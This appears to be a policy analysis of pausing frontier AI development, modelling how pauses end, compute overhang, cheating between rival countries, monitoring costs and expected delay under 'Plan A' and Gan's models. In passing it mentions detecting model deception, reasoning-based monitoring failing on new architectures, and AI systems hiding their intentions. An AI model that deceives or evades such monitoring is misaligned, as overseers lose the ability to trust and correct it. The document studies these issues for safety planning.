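Gan's twelve-month safety pause at the start, followed by development at the normal pace, cuts the risk of catastrophe by 60 points if everything researchers learn still applies to later models. The reduction is 44 points if half of that knowledge survives to the end of the takeoff period. By the same method, it would be about 15 points if only a tenth survived.

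Those shares are assumptions. They also spread the loss smoothly over the capability range, so if half survives to the end, 71 percent survives to the middle. A sudden loss would be worse. For example, if monitoring depended on reading a model's written reasoning, it could work well for several generations of models and then fail when developers adopted a design that reasoned in another form.

Gan assumes that how outdated knowledge becomes depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. A sprint therefore doesn't make old findings less useful for a given model, but it leaves researchers less time to replace them. If research productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2. Tripling productivity alone leaves the best start at month 0, and losing half the knowledge alone moves it only to month 2.1.

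To measure how well safety methods transfer to new models, researchers could, for example, develop a way of detecting deception on one model, then record how often it worked unchanged on the next few. They would also need to record how long any repairs took. If repairs took days, a sprint would do little damage, but if they took months, researchers might never have a working method for the newest model.

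## How a pause ends

An overhang speeds up AI progress only if governments lift a pause's limits or someone evades them, so its effects depend on how the pause ends.

AI Impacts lists several ways a cap on training compute could end suddenly. Governments might let it expire, or lift it when developers meet an agreed condition. A court might strike it down, or a rival's success might frighten a government into repealing it. Governments could also raise the limit gradually, or never lift it.

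### A fixed expiry date

If everyone knows when a pause will end, developers can reserve chips, collect data and plan training runs for the day it ends. Investors also have more reason to keep buying chips. So a pause with a fixed end date probably leads to more catch-up than an open-ended pause of the same length. In Gan's base case, developers who resume after 24 months go four times as fast as they would have at the same level without a pause, and the net delay is 12.5 months.

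A fixed end date may arrive before anyone knows how to build stronger AI safely. Scher and colleagues would therefore keep their ban until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Plan A aims to restart development in 2040, but according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. One drawback of having no fixed date is that a country secretly breaking the agreement has no deadline to meet.

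### Why agreements have a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long two rivals would keep to a pause when one country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. Copying closes about 11 percent of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. There is less to copy as the gap narrows, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

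If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but Gan assumes their compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips and needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

The leader's response window is the time it has to discover cheating and restart its own programme. As the window shrinks, inspectors have less time to find a secret project, so the countries need more intensive monitoring to deter one. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

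To find out when, Gan gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors find cheating at an average rate of m times a month, a country that cheats for a window of w months escapes detection with probability e^(−mw). If inspectors catch it, the other country restarts and both end up racing. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

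3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This means mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, which corresponds to a 32 percent chance of detection, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m in the same units. Neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

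| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 | 1.0 |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer pay for enough monitoring. If the leader needed a month to restart its programme, cooperation would last only until month 14.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin.

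Other terms could make cooperation last longer. If the agreement also required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, complying would be safer and worth more to both countries. Gan estimates that cooperation would then last through month 25.5. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last through month 31.8. This second date depends on the length of the pause, which Gan sets at 36 months, because after month 31.8 the leader is due to restart before a cheating follower could catch up.

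An expiry date offers some protection against cheating. A twelve-month pause would not give the follower enough time to overtake the leader. By Gan's figures, monitoring becomes too expensive in month 18.9 and the follower then needs 6.9 months to catch up, so the longest fixed pause that would hold throughout is about 26 months.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan chose the national values and monitoring costs for illustration, and the dates depend heavily on them. When he uses the risks from his takeoff model instead, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating. The leader's threat to restart therefore becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation lasts only until month 10.4. If the risk of full-speed development is 25 percent instead of 75, cooperation is worth less and ends almost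 immediately.

The values also assume that a country gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a rival that has paused. In Gan's scenario, even if a follower cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader did nothing, the leader would still finish the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower would have nobody to borrow methods from once it got ahead. The time needed to overtake therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to attack its rival.

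More evenly matched countries have less time to begin an agreement. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for an agreement to begin at the original monitoring cost.

If chips accumulate quickly during a pause, developers can make up much of the lost time afterward, so the net delay is small, but the response window also shrinks quickly. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the window wouldn't shrink, but developers wouldn't make up any lost time.

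### Comparison with Plan A

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, from 2035 to 2040. If it began in January 2035, month 18.9 would fall in July 2036 and month 25.5 in February 2037. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until about month 37, because the scheduled restart would still be far away. None of these terms alone would make cooperation last the full five years.

But Plan A would also slow the growth of compute. Forethought cites a planned increase of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after 2033. At the middle of that range, compute would double about every 18 months instead of every six. If we refit Gan's model to that rate and keep the initial catch-up time at 12 months, cooperation lasts until about month 50. Equal safety research would extend it past month 60.

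Plan A would also make the two countries more evenly matched, because China would nearly catch up in compute and could use published algorithms. For equally capable countries, Gan's window for cooperation depends on how long a lead a cheater would need to gain a decisive advantage. If the cheater needs 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 at his rate of compute growth and until about month 31 at Plan A's. A five-year pause might therefore survive between a clear leader and a follower, but it would be much harder to sustain between equals.

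### Collapse and secret breach

Agreements can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 during the war in Ukraine and that expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted about two years after it took effect.

If a 36-month pause collapsed after 12 months, the net delay in Gan's base case would be 5.2 months instead of 21.6. But researchers would lose two years of preparation, and developers might resume work during an international crisis.

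The later a pause collapses, the more compute it would release. Forethought calculates that if Plan A failed in 2033, an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast as without the plan, so a process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If the plan failed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and the same process would take less than a day. These figures use the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes the explosion five times as fast. Under Gan's square-root relationship between compute and speed, the same growth in compute would make it 10 times as fast in 2033 and 100 times as fast in 2040. At the 2040 speed, the year-long process would still take less than four days.

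A secret project would have far fewer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's designers expect inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips and estimate that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the rest. Gan's equation implies that a project with 1.5 percent of a leading developer's compute, all devoted to research and with no new chips, would need about 15 years to get through the takeoff period. Better algorithms could shorten this considerably.

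A country that cheated inside monitored data centres could move much faster. Radar can detect a missile launch, but *AI 2040*, a critique of Plan A, argues that experts might disagree about whether a rival had begun a dangerous AI programme. Forethought adds that the other country might not carry out its threat to destroy the cheater's data centres, since it would lose its own as well. If it raced instead, both countries could use the whole overhang.

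### Raising the limit gradually

Governments can let developers use an overhang gradually by raising a cap on the size of training runs. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations when developers could manage 10^28, and the largest run they could manage grows fourfold a year. If governments also raise the cap fourfold a year, it stays a hundredfold below what developers could manage. If they raise it tenfold a year, the gap closes in about five years. At the tenfold rate, the cap would delay a run of 10^28 operations by two years, but a run of 10^30 by only about eight months.

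A rising cap can also be easier to enforce than a fixed one. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to break a fixed cap, so inspectors have more companies to watch. Raising the cap keeps that number down, provided the newly permitted models are safe enough.

The next table applies gradual relaxation to Gan's base case after a twelve-month pause. In the middle two rows, developers are at first allowed to use only a quarter of their usual share of compute for research, which makes them half as fast as they would be without the limit. The limit then rises so that their permitted speed increases steadily. Speeds are relative to development at the same capability level without a pause.

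| How the limit ends | Speed on resuming | Speed at the end of the takeoff period | Takeoff period ends | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 2 times | 1.35 times | month 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| Over one year | same | 1.5 times | month 25.1 | 7.1 months |
| Over two years | same | 1.3 times | month 26.8 | 8.8 months |
| Never faster than the old pace | same | same | month 30 | 12 months |

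Relaxing the limit gradually adds delay because developers can't use all their new compute immediately. It also means the fastest catch-up happens later, when models are more capable. If the limit is relaxed over one year, developers avoid the initial doubling in speed but finish the takeoff period faster than if the limit had ended all at once. If most of the danger comes near the end of that period, as Gan assumes, relaxing the limit over a short time could be worse than ending it all at once. A limit on speed would have to last until the most dangerous stage was over.

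### When a rival forces the pace

A government acting alone may not be able to keep to a slow timetable for lifting its limits. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could loosen its risk limit if China accelerated. In Gan's scenario, the follower catches up after the leader has paused alone for 12 months. The follower's research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at full speed, so the leader could restart at half speed and still pull ahead. If the follower's research were 71 percent as fast, the leader would have to lift its limits more quickly to avoid falling behind.

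A slow release can raise global risk even if the leader stays ahead. In Gan's scenario, a cap on monthly risk lowers the probability that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But when a competing follower is included, the same cap raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most near the end, which gives the follower time to develop equally dangerous systems with less safety research.

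Plan A tries to avoid this by having the United States and China raise a shared ceiling at the same time and rate, but they would have to agree on each increase. *AI 2040* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one of Plan A's examples, American officials want to ban a method that lets AI learn on the job, Chinese officials think it is safe, and the two presidents have to bargain over it. A country that was falling behind in areas other than AI might push for a faster increase, and one that feared losing control might refuse any increase.

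### A pause that never ends

If development never resumes, no catch-up offsets the delay. Bostrom's count adds 62 million deaths for each year after superintelligence would have arrived, assuming superintelligence would have prevented them. Over 50 years, that comes to about 3.1 billion. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a 50-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 39 percentage points to break even on this simple count. Better ordinary medicine or giving weight to future generations would lower that threshold.

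A temporary pause could become permanent without anyone planning it, as Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 led to a lasting phase-out. Governments might require proof that a new AI system is safe, and researchers might never be able to prove that it isn't hiding its intentions. The overhang could also make governments more reluctant to lift the pause the longer it lasted, because they would expect a larger jump in capabilities.

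In the 2023 debate in which Belrose opposed a pause, another opponent estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of restrictions that would have no predictable end and would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He argued that keeping them in place for decades would probably require a world government and intrusive surveillance. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so even a ban that made chips ten times as expensive might lose its effect within a decade.

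Critics of this argument replied that governments would rather lift a pause than accept a global police state, and might also lift it to keep up with countries that had looser rules. One supporter of a moratorium said experts could approve particular kinds of AI as they became confident that each was safe, and compared this to a ban on nuclear tests, which doesn't prevent the use of nuclear power. Another commenter thought treaties and close monitoring of chip production could hold AI back for centuries without universal surveillance.

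Given these replies, a permanent halt to all AI progress seems less likely, but a very long delay is still possible if governments approve only weak systems. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the danger from secret projects would grow over that time. A pause intended to last forever may therefore end when someone breaks it, after people have already suffered most of the harm from delay.

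### Expected net delay

Nobody knows in advance how a pause will end, so we have to weigh each ending by its probability. Suppose governments plan a 24-month pause at the start of Gan's takeoff period. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The last case uses a 30-year pause because any chance of an endless one would make the expected delay infinite.

| Ending | Illustrative probability | Speed on resuming | Net delay | Contribution to expected delay |
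|---|---|---|---|---|
| All limits end after 24 months | 30% | 4 times | 12.5 months | 3.8 months |
| Gradual release over a year, starting after 24 months | 30% | 2 times | 14.7 months | 4.4 months |
| Collapse after 12 months | 35% | 2 times | 5.2 months | 1.8 months |
| The pause lasts 30 years | 5% | no useful estimate | about 342 months | 17.1 months |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **27.1 months** |

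The 5 percent chance of a 30-year pause accounts for almost two-thirds of the expected delay. Without that possibility, and with the other probabilities scaled up to total 100 percent, the expected delay would be 10.5 months. By Bostrom's count, expected deaths would fall from about 140 million to about 54 million, again assuming that superintelligence arrives safely.

The estimate for the 30-year pause barely depends on how fast chips improve, because catch-up can offset at most 18 months of it. Across all four endings, catch-up offsets 9.5 months on average. Reducing the chance of the 30-year pause from 5 percent to 1 percent would shorten the expected delay by about 13 months.
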